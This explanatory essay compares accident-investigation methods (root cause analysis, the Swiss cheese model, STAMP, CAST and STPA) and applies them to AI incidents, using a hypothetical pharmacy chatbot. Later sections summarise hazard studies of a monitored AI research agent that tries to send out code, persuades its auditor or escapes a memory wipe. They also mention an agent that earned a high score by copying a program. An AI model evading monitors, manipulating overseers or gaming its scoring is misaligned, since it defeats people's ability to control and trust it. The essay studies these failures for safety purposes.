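Hospitals have used root cause analysis long enough for researchers to examine the results. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who received the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the mistake and replaced the lens safely. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that a double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol emphasising the surgeon's responsibility for selecting the lens, trained its staff, improved its records and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

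The largest body of evidence here comes from *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017), which covers all 302 root cause analyses that a large American teaching hospital carried out on serious events from 2001 to 2008. The investigating teams proposed solutions in only 106. In the others, they decided that staff had met the standard of care and no action was needed. Some of those decisions were probably right, since very ill patients can die despite good treatment.

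The 106 analyses contained 499 proposed solutions. Training was the most common, at 20 per cent, followed by changes to a process at 19.6 per cent and reminders of an existing policy at 15.2 per cent. Changes to the physical environment made up 4.8 per cent and changes to computer systems 4.6 per cent. Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard by redesign, or putting a barrier in front of it, to warning people about it. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor and recommended reminding staff of the policy.

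Twenty-five of the analyses concerned objects left inside patients, and these cases continued throughout the eight years. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year. If that was typical, an object was left behind in roughly one operation in 11,000. A surgeon could fairly call that rare, but the hospital still had about three cases a year.

Neither paper can show how many accidents root cause analysis prevented. Kellogg and colleagues studied one hospital, which left objects in 25 patients but might have left them in 50 without the method. They did not measure whether staff carried out each recommendation, and they note that no trial had tested the method's effectiveness. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45 and 70 per cent of recommended actions. So when an accident recurs, the team may have found the wrong cause, chosen a weak remedy or had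 its advice ignored.

The ranking of remedies may not carry over directly to AI. Nurses forget their training and new nurses arrive, while retraining a model changes its behaviour in every later conversation. But adding "be careful with medicines" to a company chatbot's instructions is close to putting up a poster. Preventing the chatbot from answering any question about combining medicines is closer to removing the hazard, though some customers would then get no useful answer at night.

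As Rasmussen's stop rule would predict, hospital teams also avoid causes that they can't fix. Peerally and colleagues write that investigators may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out whatever their organisation can't directly control, such as equipment suppliers. The pharmacy chain would have the same difficulty if it rented its model from an AI developer. It could rewrite its own instructions but could not inspect the model's training data, so its investigators would probably write much more about the instructions than about the training.

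### The case for root cause analysis

A company can do a root cause analysis quickly. At the American hospital, teams of six to eight people usually met once or twice and finished within 60 days. Beginners can learn the five whys in one lesson, and it leaves them with something to do, whereas a diagram with 75 causes may leave managers unsure where to start. A newsletter for practitioners, Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), defended root cause analysis against both hospital papers.

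Critics of root cause analysis still want to keep much of it. Peerally and colleagues call it promising and attribute part of its poor record to hospitals giving the work to local staff, whereas other high-risk industries would use trained accident investigators. Card would abandon the five whys in investigations but keep them in the classroom. He recommends causal trees and other methods that follow several causes at once. The evidence is therefore strongest against single causal chains and weak remedies, and is not a reason to stop looking for causes.

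An AI company that receives hundreds of complaints a day can't investigate each one for 60 days. Peerally and colleagues recommend analysing incidents in groups, partly because a single inquiry can't show whether an event keeps recurring. They warn that an organisation may otherwise put its resources into preventing one very rare event and neglect the conditions that allowed it. At the pharmacy, ten complaints about different medicines might all involve shortened conversations, and investigators who looked only at the worst complaint wouldn't notice the pattern.

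Software might help with the grouping. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a four-week course project, Mylius (2024) used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, so that researchers could combine the results from many cases. Mylius later built a tool that sorts reports in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing how eight language models and expert reviewers classified incidents.

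An inferred cause is harder to check than a classification of harm, because a report usually includes who was hurt but may not include the cause. A news article about the pharmacy would describe the bad advice and quote the company. If the company called it an edge case, a language model asked for the cause might repeat that explanation.

### Slices and holes

The British psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew the first version of the Swiss cheese model on a napkin in a pub in 1987. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), Wreathall drew overlapping planes to represent a system's defences, and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, who led Australia's air accident investigators, later suggested the comparison with cheese.

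*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented doctors with a version of the Swiss cheese model in which each slice is a layer of defence, such as an alarm, a trained person or a procedure. Every layer has weaknesses, represented by holes, but a hole in one layer seldom causes harm because the next layer stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in all the layers line up and the hazard passes through.

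The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and others have left in the system, sometimes through decisions that were sensible at the time. They can stay harmless for years, and an organisation can look for them before anyone gets hurt. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed. At the pharmacy, an engineer who turned off the filter that evening would have committed an active failure, while the unreadable leaflets are a latent condition.

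An AI system may have no human operator to make the last mistake. The Swiss cheese model can still describe such an accident, because Reason, after studying the Challenger disaster and others, added a route by which managers' decisions weaken the defences directly. In the pharmacy case, nobody did anything wrong on the night, and every hole in the defences could be latent.

The Swiss cheese model is better than the five whys at showing several causes, but it does little to help investigators find the holes or judge which were most important. People also understand the model differently. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, showed health professionals the diagram without labels. Larouzee and Le Coze report that all of them had said they were comfortable with the model, but only about 30 per cent identified an active error as one of the holes.

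### Three safeguards with one weakness

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards against dangerous advice, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, meaning one safeguard's failure doesn't change the chance that the others fail, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). A company could reasonably describe that as a freak coincidence.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three. That cause occurs once in 1,000 times, and whenever it does, nothing stops the dangerous advice. The remaining failures are independent and coincide less than once in a million times (0.009³), so all three safeguards fail together about once in 1,000 times. That is roughly a thousand times more often than before, although each safeguard's own failure rate is unchanged.

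| Design | If failures are independent | If a tenth share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth safeguard of the same kind | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Three safeguards, each ten times as reliable | 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce the chance of all of them failing together. If the company instead cut the share of each safeguard's failures caused by that weakness from a tenth to a hundredth, the original three would fail together about once in 10,000 times. Making each of the three ten times as reliable would bring the same improvement.

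Shared causes are common in hospitals. To avoid operating on the wrong side of a patient, staff may label the scans, mark the patient's skin at the first meeting with the surgeon and check the records again in the operating room. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), points out that an emergency can defeat all three checks. A technician in a hurry mislabels the scan, the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room, and the patient is unconscious and can't correct anyone. AHRQ warns that poor work schedules and badly designed equipment are so common that many of the holes are already lined up, and the patient may have only one layer of protection left.

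AI safeguards can easily fail for the same reason. A company may build its filter from the same model that writes the answers, so that an error about decongestants affects both. Models from two companies may have learned that error from the same web pages. Engineers may test every safeguard with the same set of questions and so miss the same gap in each. In a robotaxi, emergency braking is a poor backup if it relies on the same list of objects as the ordinary driving software, because both will treat a child mislabeled on that list as a road sign.

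One decision can also weaken several safeguards at once, as OpenAI's choice of settings did in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone counting the company's usual safeguards would have overestimated how many were in place.

AI reviewers may share weaknesses with the systems they review. The AI agents that read transcripts for METR tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. This may be because the reviewers ran on a model that some of the attackers had also used, though a different model might have done the same.

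Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts or data, because some cases are difficult for all of them. Suppose 1 per cent of questions are so confusing that each of three unrelated safeguards misses half of them, while each misses only about 0.5 per cent of the rest. Each fails on about one in 100 questions overall. But one in eight of the confusing questions gets past all three, or about one in 800 of all questions. The company could truthfully say that nearly every accident involved an unusual question, but it should still have expected those accidents.

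Companies can measure how often two filters fail together. They could give both filters the same 100,000 dangerous answers and count the ones that both miss. If each filter misses 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss about ten of the same answers. If a tenth of each filter's misses come from a shared cause, the number will be about 108. The result depends on the examples, though, and a set with no confusing questions would make the filters look more independent than they are.

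### Does the model treat accidents as random?

Leveson writes that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers and "some randomness" in whether the holes line up (*Applying systems thinking to analyze and learn from events*, 2010, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze). She calls it another version of the domino model, a 1930s theory in which each event in an accident causes the next, and says that it ignores underlying causes other than missing barriers. Kroll and colleagues similarly describe the Swiss cheese model as an older idea "in which failure is assumed to be random".

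If that is right, the Swiss cheese model is little help in checking a claim of bad luck, because it explains every accident partly by bad luck. A company could find a hole in each of its safeguards, report that the holes happened to line up, and consider the accident explained.

Reason himself explains the holes differently. He became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot while making tea as his cat howled for food. He noted that the mistake was not random, because he was doing two similar tasks at once. His 1990 definition of error excludes failures due to "the intervention of some chance agency". In the 2000 article, he writes that "far from being random, mishaps tend to fall into recurrent patterns", and that the same circumstances can lead different people into similar errors.

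The latent conditions in Reason's model, such as understaffing and time pressure, could weaken several layers at once, so the layers are unlikely to fail independently. A hospital with too few nurses is likely to have worse wristband checks and worse supervision on the same shift.

The same article could still lead readers to think of chance. Reason describes holes that are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location" and that cause harm when they "momentarily line up". He never says that they move at random, but the passage doesn't explain what moves them. Perneger summarised the model as one in which the holes "open and close at random" and line up by chance. Leveson's criticism is therefore fair as a response to a common reading of the model, even if it misrepresents what Reason wrote.

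Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model partly by pointing out that critics focus on the simplified drawing from 2000 and neglect Reason's earlier versions, which show how managers' decisions affect the workplace and the defences. They also correct Leveson's claim that the final event in the model is an operator's unsafe act, when it is the accident itself. These are good replies to the comparison with dominoes, but they do not show whether the barriers are independent.

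In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023), Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written about major industrial accidents, agrees that the barriers in the Swiss cheese model are often not fully independent but says that this is "not the fault of the model". Unlike dominoes in a row, a barrier normally holds when the one before it fails. On this view, major accidents happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, usually for organisational reasons, rather than through extremely improbable coincidences.

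Both sides have interests in the dispute. Hopkins was writing for a volume in Reason's honour, and Reason and Wreathall ran a consultancy together. Larouzee and Le Coze suggest that some critics had rival methods to promote, though they admit that scientific and commercial motives are hard to separate. The charge about independence doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it is easiest to resolve by separating the model's picture from the calculations people base on it. Reason accepted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. The model contains no probabilities, so people who multiply the failure rates of its layers are adding their own assumption that the layers fail independently.

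Reason also worried about the opposite mistake, writing in 1997 that investigators might have gone too far in tracing accidents to decisions remote from them in time and place. As with Turner's warning signs, a longer search will always find more latent conditions, so a list of six weaknesses at the pharmacy would prove little by itself. The investigators would need to show which safeguards each weakness affected. For example, they could convert the scanned leaflet to text, ask the customer's question again and check whether both the model and the filter now caught the danger.

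## How does STAMP explain an accident in which nothing broke?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, created STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) for accidents like the one at the pharmacy, in which every part of the chatbot worked as intended. The most common accident models assume that accidents happen because a part fails, which implies that more reliable parts will prevent them. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson accepts this for the relatively simple machines of the past, but not for systems that combine software, people and organisations. In *Software System Safety* (2004), she calls accidents that arise from interactions among components "system accidents", which can happen even if no component fails.

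STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control. Investigators ask what should have kept the system's behaviour within safe limits, and why it did not.

### Controllers and what they know

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet to stay out of a hazardous state. For the pharmacy, one constraint would be that the chatbot must not tell a customer a medicine is suitable without considering her other medicines. A controller is any person, organisation or program responsible for enforcing a constraint. It does this through control actions, such as an order, a software setting or a decision to block an answer, and it receives feedback on the results.

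A controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. A person's process model consists of beliefs about the system, and a program's consists of stored data and its designers' assumptions. A controller can follow every rule and still act on a false process model.

Controllers usually form a hierarchy. A medicines regulator makes rules for the pharmacy company, managers set targets for engineers, engineers write the chatbot's instructions, and the filter blocks answers that contradict the leaflet. Feedback should travel back up the hierarchy through logs, complaints and incident reports.

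Several of these controllers had a false picture on the night of the accident. The chatbot's shortened version of the conversation no longer mentioned the customer's tablets. The engineers had assumed the chatbot would identify which warnings applied to her. If managers judged the chatbot by how many questions it settled without staff, they would have counted this conversation as a success.

Google, which uses STAMP to analyse its own services, borrows a checklist from W. Ross Ashby's work on cybernetics: a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a model of the system and a way to observe its state. The pharmacy's filter had a goal and could block an answer, but it could not observe what else the customer was taking. Even if it had compared answers with leaflets perfectly, it would not have helped her.

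### Four ways a control action can be unsafe

Leveson's method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for hazards before anyone gets hurt. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the controllers, control actions and feedback, and ask how each action could be unsafe. Then they work out how a controller might come to take an unsafe action, or how the system might fail to carry out a safe one.

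An action can be unsafe in four ways. The examples below all concern a decision by the pharmacy's staff to suspend the chatbot's answers about medicines.

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | Staff leave the chatbot running after learning that it loses details of customers' medicines |
| The controller takes an action that creates a hazard | Staff suspend it overnight, and a customer who has taken too many tablets gets no warning |
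| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff suspend it two days after the first serious complaint |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | Staff restart it before anyone has tested the repair |

The same action can therefore be safe one night and unsafe another, which is hard to show in a list of parts and their failure rates.

A 2021 outage at Google involved the second kind. One of the company's programs reduces a service's quota, the computing resources reserved for it, if the service consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure that was much too low for one critical service, and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. Google's system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but never notified anyone. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

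The measurement of the service's use had gone wrong, so this was not purely an accident in which nothing broke. But the program that cut the quota did what its designers intended, and a more reliable version would have made the same cut. Google writes that its engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program adjusted quotas but had understood the feedback less well, and that it found the same imbalance in other systems.

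### The steps of a CAST investigation

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies STAMP to an accident that has already happened. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) divides an investigation into five steps.

Investigators first identify the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint that the system violated and the events leading up to the harm. MIT OpenCourseWare teaches students to describe the hazard as a state of the whole system, not as the behaviour of one component. At the pharmacy, the hazard could be "customers receive advice that ignores their other medicines", but not "the program deleted the tablets", which already places the blame on one component.

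They then draw the control structure. In the third step they record each controller's safety responsibilities, its role in the loss and the reasons for what it did. Those reasons include its process model and the circumstances it was working in. An investigator who learned that the pharmacy's engineers had removed details of customers' medicines to protect privacy would need to find out whether anyone had told them that the chatbot used those details to choose warnings.

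In the fourth step, investigators examine the structure as a whole for missing feedback, poor coordination between controllers, and changes that have weakened the controls over time. The pharmacy's privacy rule and its rule about short answers might each have been harmless until the company adopted the other. In the last step, investigators draw up a programme of improvements.

### Why CAST asks about controls and not about odds

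Leveson's STPA handbook, which Google quotes, defines a hazard in terms of worst-case conditions, so unusual conditions are hard to use as an explanation for an accident. Investigators assume that bad conditions will occur at some point and ask why the system was in a state where those conditions could cause harm.

The assumption makes most sense when a hazard lasts a long time. If a system stays in a hazardous state and the conditions that cause harm have a 2 per cent chance of arising each week, the chance of harm within six months is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁶). The week of the accident will look unlucky, but the company had 26 weeks to notice the hazard. At Google, the mistaken quota was pending for weeks, and anyone who knew about it could have cancelled it.

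Controls also tend to weaken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) summarises Leveson as finding that organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and that their picture of the system goes out of date. Several weaknesses may build up before an event exposes them. An investigator who calculates the odds of that event from last year's records assumes that the controls have not weakened since.

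Finding a missing control is also useful in practice, because the company can then add it. The pharmacy can't choose which medicines its customers buy elsewhere, but it can make the chatbot ask about them. Knowing that the accident was improbable only helps the company estimate how long it may be until the next one.

### The misnamed cities

Google has used CAST on major incidents for about three years. In *The Case of the Misnamed Cities*, Google engineer Barroso (2026) published an example alongside the company's earlier root cause analysis of the same event. Barroso presented it that March at SREcon, a conference for engineers who keep large computer services running. Nobody was hurt and the error did not come from an AI model, but the two analyses can be compared directly.

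Google had imported a dataset of city names from the US Census into Google Maps. The census lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)", and the word "balance" began appearing beside the names of some cities on the map. The dataset had passed an evaluation by Google's geographic data specialists before publication. After users reported the odd names, staff corrected some by hand. Engineers also restored the earlier data, and the two sets of fixes conflicted.

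The root cause analysis named two causes. The evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names, and the import policy did not specify which states the specialists should sample. Only six states contained misnamed cities, and the specialists had missed all six. In an earlier version of the talk, Barroso (2025) shows correct names in the other 44.

That would not have taken very bad luck, because a person who checked five states at random would miss all six problem states about 51 per cent of the time. With ten states, the chance would still be 24 per cent. The policy left the company exposed to a miss this likely.

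The CAST analysis covered three groups: the team responsible for importing datasets, which set the policy; the specialists, who evaluated the data and updated the names; and the engineers, who could roll the data back. The import team had not changed its policy to catch problems confined to a few states, because it believed the existing policy would catch any problem. It believed this because earlier datasets had been uniform across the country and Google had never imported a census dataset with information about cities.

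In the CAST analysis, that last fact helps to explain why the team's beliefs were wrong, and it suggests a missing control: a rule requiring the team to review its checks before importing a new kind of data. Investigators could easily have used the same fact to attribute the accident to rarity, since the company had no experience of the situation. Barroso's 2025 version of the analysis adds that the team had received only cursory feedback from earlier root cause analyses about occasions when staff had not met its policies.

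The two analyses differ most over the response. The root cause analysis listed a "quick rollback" among the things that went well. CAST found that the engineers had taken a long time to roll back the dataset because they thought a rollback was unnecessary, were unsure how widespread the problem was, and had no clear division of responsibility with the import team. Both accounts could be right if the rollback was quick once it had begun, but a reader of the root cause analysis would have had no reason to look for a delay.

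| | Root cause analysis | CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Why the names got through | A limited tool and ad hoc sampling | The same weaknesses, plus a mistaken belief that the policy would catch any problem |
| The response | Quick rollback, conflicting fixes | Late rollback, unclear responsibilities |
| Wider conditions | None named | Datasets had grown over time, weakening the controls |
| What to improve | The tool and the evaluation | The tool, the evaluation and incident response |

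The root cause analysis led to seven proposed actions. Google would change the tool by automating the detection of naming problems, explaining how to turn on specific checks, flagging characters such as slashes and brackets, and blocking the publication of large datasets with naming problems. It would change the sampling by checking prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville, sending large differences in names for manual review, and assembling a team to review datasets that could affect search in Maps.

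These actions would probably stop the word "balance" from appearing again. They would do less to prevent a different kind of error, such as cities in the wrong place, and nothing to speed up a slow response. CAST's third area, incident response, would cover the delay. For example, Google could decide in advance which team orders a rollback and how many user reports should trigger one.

Barroso also argues that fixing the sampling might not have prevented the error. If the specialists had found the bad states, the dataset should have failed its evaluation, but managers could still have overridden the result and published the dataset. Explaining an accident as a chain of events makes each event look necessary, even though the same outcome may have been possible without it.

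Barroso concludes that CAST produced far better lessons and recommendations than root cause analysis, and describes the latter as "technical only". That description is unfair to the root cause analysis of this incident, whose recommendations included a review team and a new process as well as software. The CAST analysis was also done after colleagues had already investigated the incident. Some of its extra findings might have come from any careful second reading, though investigators using CAST are specifically instructed to look for beliefs like the import team's and for unclear responsibilities.

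### CAST and AI incidents

The Software Engineering Institute, the federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University where Walsh and Schulker work, has applied the method to AI. It began with 100 cases of harm or near misses from the AI Incident Database and found seven kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These came mostly from AI systems that move, often because the system failed to keep a minimum distance from something. Other people lost their freedom, income or benefits, mainly through software that supports social, judicial and workplace decisions.

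None of the losses or hazards was specific to AI. Passing too close to a person is a hazard with many precedents, even if a robotaxi company could truthfully say that no car had ever hit a child in a yellow raincoat. The result is limited evidence, because 100 incidents in 14 categories average about seven per category whatever their causes.

Walsh and Schulker then did a full CAST analysis of the healthcare software that Kroll and colleagues also discuss, which used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. The software automatically enrolled patients in an extra-care programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, so others who needed the care had probably missed out. Nothing had broken, since the software was predicting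 costs as its developers intended.

The analysis assigns a part in the loss to four controllers:

| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital administrators | Approved software that predicted an imperfect substitute for medical need | They could not see how it worked and had no feedback on its effectiveness |
| Engineers | Chose that substitute | They had limited awareness of the medical and social context, no better measure and no feedback from hospitals |
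| The software | Did not enrol some patients with complex needs | It predicted future insurance claims, not future needs |
| Doctors | Did not enrol them either | They trusted the software and showed a similar bias |

An engineer who asked only why the scores were wrong would probably stop at the choice to predict costs. Walsh and Schulker recommend predicting something else, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has. They also recommend involving medical experts and diverse panels in the design, publishing anonymised results, and trying other ways to divide the work between software and doctors. The published results would matter most if the new measure were also biased, because hospitals could use them to find out.

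The analysis of the doctors is useful because companies often offer human review as a safeguard. Giving doctors the final decision would help only if they did not share the software's bias.

The analysis excuses the engineers partly because no better measure of need was available, but then recommends one. Perhaps hospitals had records of chronic conditions that were unavailable to the engineers, who trained the software on insurance claims. In that case, the missing control was access to the hospitals' data, and a CAST report should state who could have provided it.

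### Looking for hazards in frontier AI

Two studies from 2025 used STPA to look for failures that had not yet happened. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) considered an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Automated monitors and a human auditor check the agent's work, partly to stop it from sending confidential code outside the company. Mylius identified six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, and examined one of each in detail.

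The resulting scenarios mix technical and human causes. In one, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay shutting the agent down, because managers want the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails, and nothing in the system checks whether it worked. In a third, the agent persuades the auditor to approve something suspicious.

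Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius compared its results with an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same set-up, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The analysis used a hypothetical company, and Mylius recommends a pilot study inside a real one.

The delayed-shutdown scenario is relevant to what AI companies could have foreseen. About a year after Mylius's study, OpenAI let its hacking test continue despite the alert of 27 June. The cases differ because Mylius was writing about stolen code, and there is no evidence that commercial pressure influenced OpenAI's staff. But one researcher with no access to a company's systems had already identified a late shutdown as a danger, so it would be hard to call that part of the failure unforeseeable.

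Barrett and colleagues wanted to give safety staff a set of prompts, so they listed what could go wrong with each part of a simple loop in which people control a system that contains an AI. Controllers might underestimate the AI's abilities, or overestimate them and rely on it for work it can't do. An organisation may depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Governments or companies may relax safety rules after a quiet period, mistaking luck for evidence that the rules were unnecessary.

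The researchers tried the prompts on an invented case, in which an intelligence agency uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found the prompts easy to apply. This is a weak test because the same team wrote the prompts and the case. The study was also limited to a system already in operation, left out interactions between AI agents, and gave little attention to the managers and regulators above the controller. Much of the OpenAI break-in falls outside that scope because it involved hundreds of agents working together and leaders who did not know what their staff had found.

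### Effort and the analyst's drawing

A CAST investigation takes more work than the five whys, and companies may consider it too slow. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the most serious losses and reuse much of their work on later products. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that would probably have caused at least four fewer major incidents if they had been corrected early. Google estimates that each analysis takes weeks of an engineer's time. According to the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the company is adapting STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

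These figures come from a company that promotes the method, and they describe STPA, not CAST. A company could not do a full CAST investigation of every complaint, but it could draw its main product's control structure once and reuse it for every serious incident. Mylius points out that both methods use the same kind of diagram, so a company that has already done an STPA can start a CAST investigation quickly.

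The results depend on how the analyst models the system. Walsh and Schulker included patients, the software, doctors, administrators and engineers, but no regulator or insurer, so their analysis could not find that either of those had failed to do something. Barroso's two versions of the Maps case also differ. In the 2025 version, the engineers believed that a rollback might take a long time and that colleagues could fix the names faster by hand. In the 2026 version, they believed that the dataset did not need a rollback. The later version may simply be a shorter account for a different audience, but a company would respond differently to each. It could build a faster rollback in response to the first, and improve its information about the scale of a problem in response to the second.

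In defence of the method, a drawing at least makes an analyst's assumptions visible. A doctor who saw Walsh and Schulker's diagram could point out that it has no insurer, whereas a chain of five whys gives no hint of the chains an investigator decided not to follow. (Researchers have also tested whether analysts who use STAMP reach the same findings.)

### Likelihood and learned behaviour

Neither CAST nor STPA ranks its findings by how likely they are to cause harm. A company with 50 missing controls and enough money to add five needs another way to choose. Mylius suggests ranking them by the severity of the losses they could lead to, and argues that expert judgement may be the best available guide where data are sparse and the harm could be severe. That is reasonable for a failure that has never happened, but it would ignore the evidence in the pharmacy's millions of logged conversations.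 The company could use CAST to find that shortened conversations leave out customers' medicines, and its logs to count how often this happens.

CAST doesn't estimate likelihood, so investigators who use it may also be too hard on a company that accepted a small risk for good reasons. In the robotaxi crash caused by a cosmic ray, the more expensive memory chip would count as a missing control, and investigators can name one after almost any accident. CAST's third step covers the company's beliefs, but the method has no rule for when a risk is small enough to accept.

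A more basic doubt is whether STAMP can fully explain accidents involving machine learning. STAMP describes controllers that enforce constraints using a process model, and with ordinary software an engineer can read the constraints and the process model in the code. Nobody writes a large language model's behaviour line by line, and engineers cannot simply look up what it has represented about a customer. A CAST report might therefore explain everything around the pharmacy's chatbot but not why the model gave that answer.

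Mylius replies that hazards can arise from the system in which a company deploys a model, and that analysts can study this system without understanding the model's inner workings. Barrett and colleagues compare AI systems to people, whom STAMP has always included even though they are also hard to see inside and sometimes deceive their managers. They acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because an AI system may act much faster than a person and deceive on a much larger scale. They consider it an open question whether the method can deal with AI far more capable than today's. They add that if nobody can design an effective control structure for such an AI, people might at least discover this by trying to draw one, in time not to build the AI.

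Investigators can also draw the training process as a control structure. The software that scores a model's attempts is a controller, its scores are control actions, and whatever it can detect about each attempt is its feedback. For the OpenAI agent that earned a high score by copying a program, a CAST investigator would ask whether the scoring software could detect how the agent had produced its answer, and who was responsible for checking that it could.

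## What does the new view of human error change?

A CAST investigation records why each controller acted as it did. When the controller is a person, investigators often give "human error" as the reason and stop there. Some researchers have argued since the 1940s that this explains very little, and their alternative is now called the new view of human error.

### Cause or symptom

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, describes an old and a new view of human error. On the old view, the system is basically safe and unreliable people are the main threat to it, so managers protect it through selection, training, procedures, automation and discipline. On the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system, so an investigator who finds one still has to explain it. Staff have to pursue several goals at once, such as punctuality and safety, and their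 mistakes are linked to their tools, tasks and surroundings.

*Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, gives an early example. In the 1940s investigators blamed military air crashes on pilots, because the aircraft could fly and other pilots flew them safely. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied cockpits and found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when they were busy. Pilots usually noticed in time, and a crash or near miss happened only when the mistake coincided with something else. Each crash could look like one pilot's lapse, even though the mistakes behind it were common and came from the design of the cockpit.

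Woods and Cook say that researchers are very poor at predicting when people will make errors or how many they will make, but often good at predicting what kind. So even if a company is right that nobody could have predicted an operator's mistake on a particular afternoon, it may still have had good reason to expect mistakes of that kind.

### Local rationality

The new view relies on the principle of local rationality, which is that people do what seems reasonable to them, given what they know, what they want and what they are paying attention to. In 1989 a regional airline's jet crashed on take-off at Dryden, Ontario, with ice on its wings, an accident that was easy to blame on a reckless pilot.

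Woods and Cook describe the captain's position. He had wanted to leave some passengers behind and fly direct, but the company told him to offload fuel instead, which meant stopping at Dryden to refuel. The aircraft's auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment for restarting jet engines, so he had to keep the engines running. Safety rules prohibited de-icing with an engine running. Freezing rain began, and he had to wait for another aircraft to land. If he had refused to take off, he would have stranded a full plane and might have faced sanctions.

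Dekker writes that people's actions must make sense to them, because otherwise they would not take them. This is hard to disprove, since an investigator can find some reason behind almost any action, so local rationality works better as an instruction to keep looking for reasons than as a theory. Finding a reason does not show that it was a good one, since a saboteur's actions also make sense to the saboteur. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* warns investigators to examine people's intentions and not assume them.

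Dekker also argues that investigators construct causes as much as they find them. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report attributed the crew's errors partly to their hurry to land, citing remarks from the cockpit recording. Dekker objects that the remarks were spread over more than half an hour of flying, and that each had its own context. The investigators had picked them out because they already knew how the flight ended.

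Some explanations are still better than others. Dekker wants investigators to show how they got from each piece of evidence to each conclusion, so that others can check their reasoning. The argument is also stronger for a cause like "haste", which is an interpretation of what people said, than for a fault in the pharmacy's filter, because engineers can test whether the filter misses an unsafe answer.

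### "Human error" and "edge case"

An investigator who blames an accident on a few bad employees treats them as unrepresentative of the others who do the job. Dekker points out that this lets people keep believing the system is safe. A company that calls an accident an edge case treats the situation as unrepresentative in the same way.

| | "Human error" | "Edge case" |
|---|---|---|
| What was abnormal | The person | The situation |
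| What people leave unexamined | The design of the work | The training data and the tests |
| A typical remedy | Retrain or dismiss the person | Add the situation to the training data |

Dekker notes that after an accident, designers and governing bodies may claim that the system has passed its tests, meets every standard and gives adequate warnings, if only people would look at them. A robotaxi company could say most of the same things about a child in a yellow raincoat. *The two meanings of edge case*, from the newsletter of the software company TinyFish, adds that organisations use the term "edge case" to present a financial decision as a technical fact, when they may mean that a situation would cost too much to accommodate.

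"Edge case" is an easier label to use than "human error" because it blames a circumstance, such as a rain shower, and leaves no accused person or family to contest the finding. Dekker describes a British military helicopter that crashed in Scotland in 1994, killing all 29 people on board. The official inquiry found the two dead pilots grossly negligent and did not look seriously into reports of uncommanded movements in the flight controls of such helicopters. The pilots' families campaigned for years, and in 2011 the government set the finding aside.

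### Hindsight bias

Knowing how an accident unfolded makes it difficult for investigators to reconstruct what people knew beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments reported in a 1975 paper, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003).

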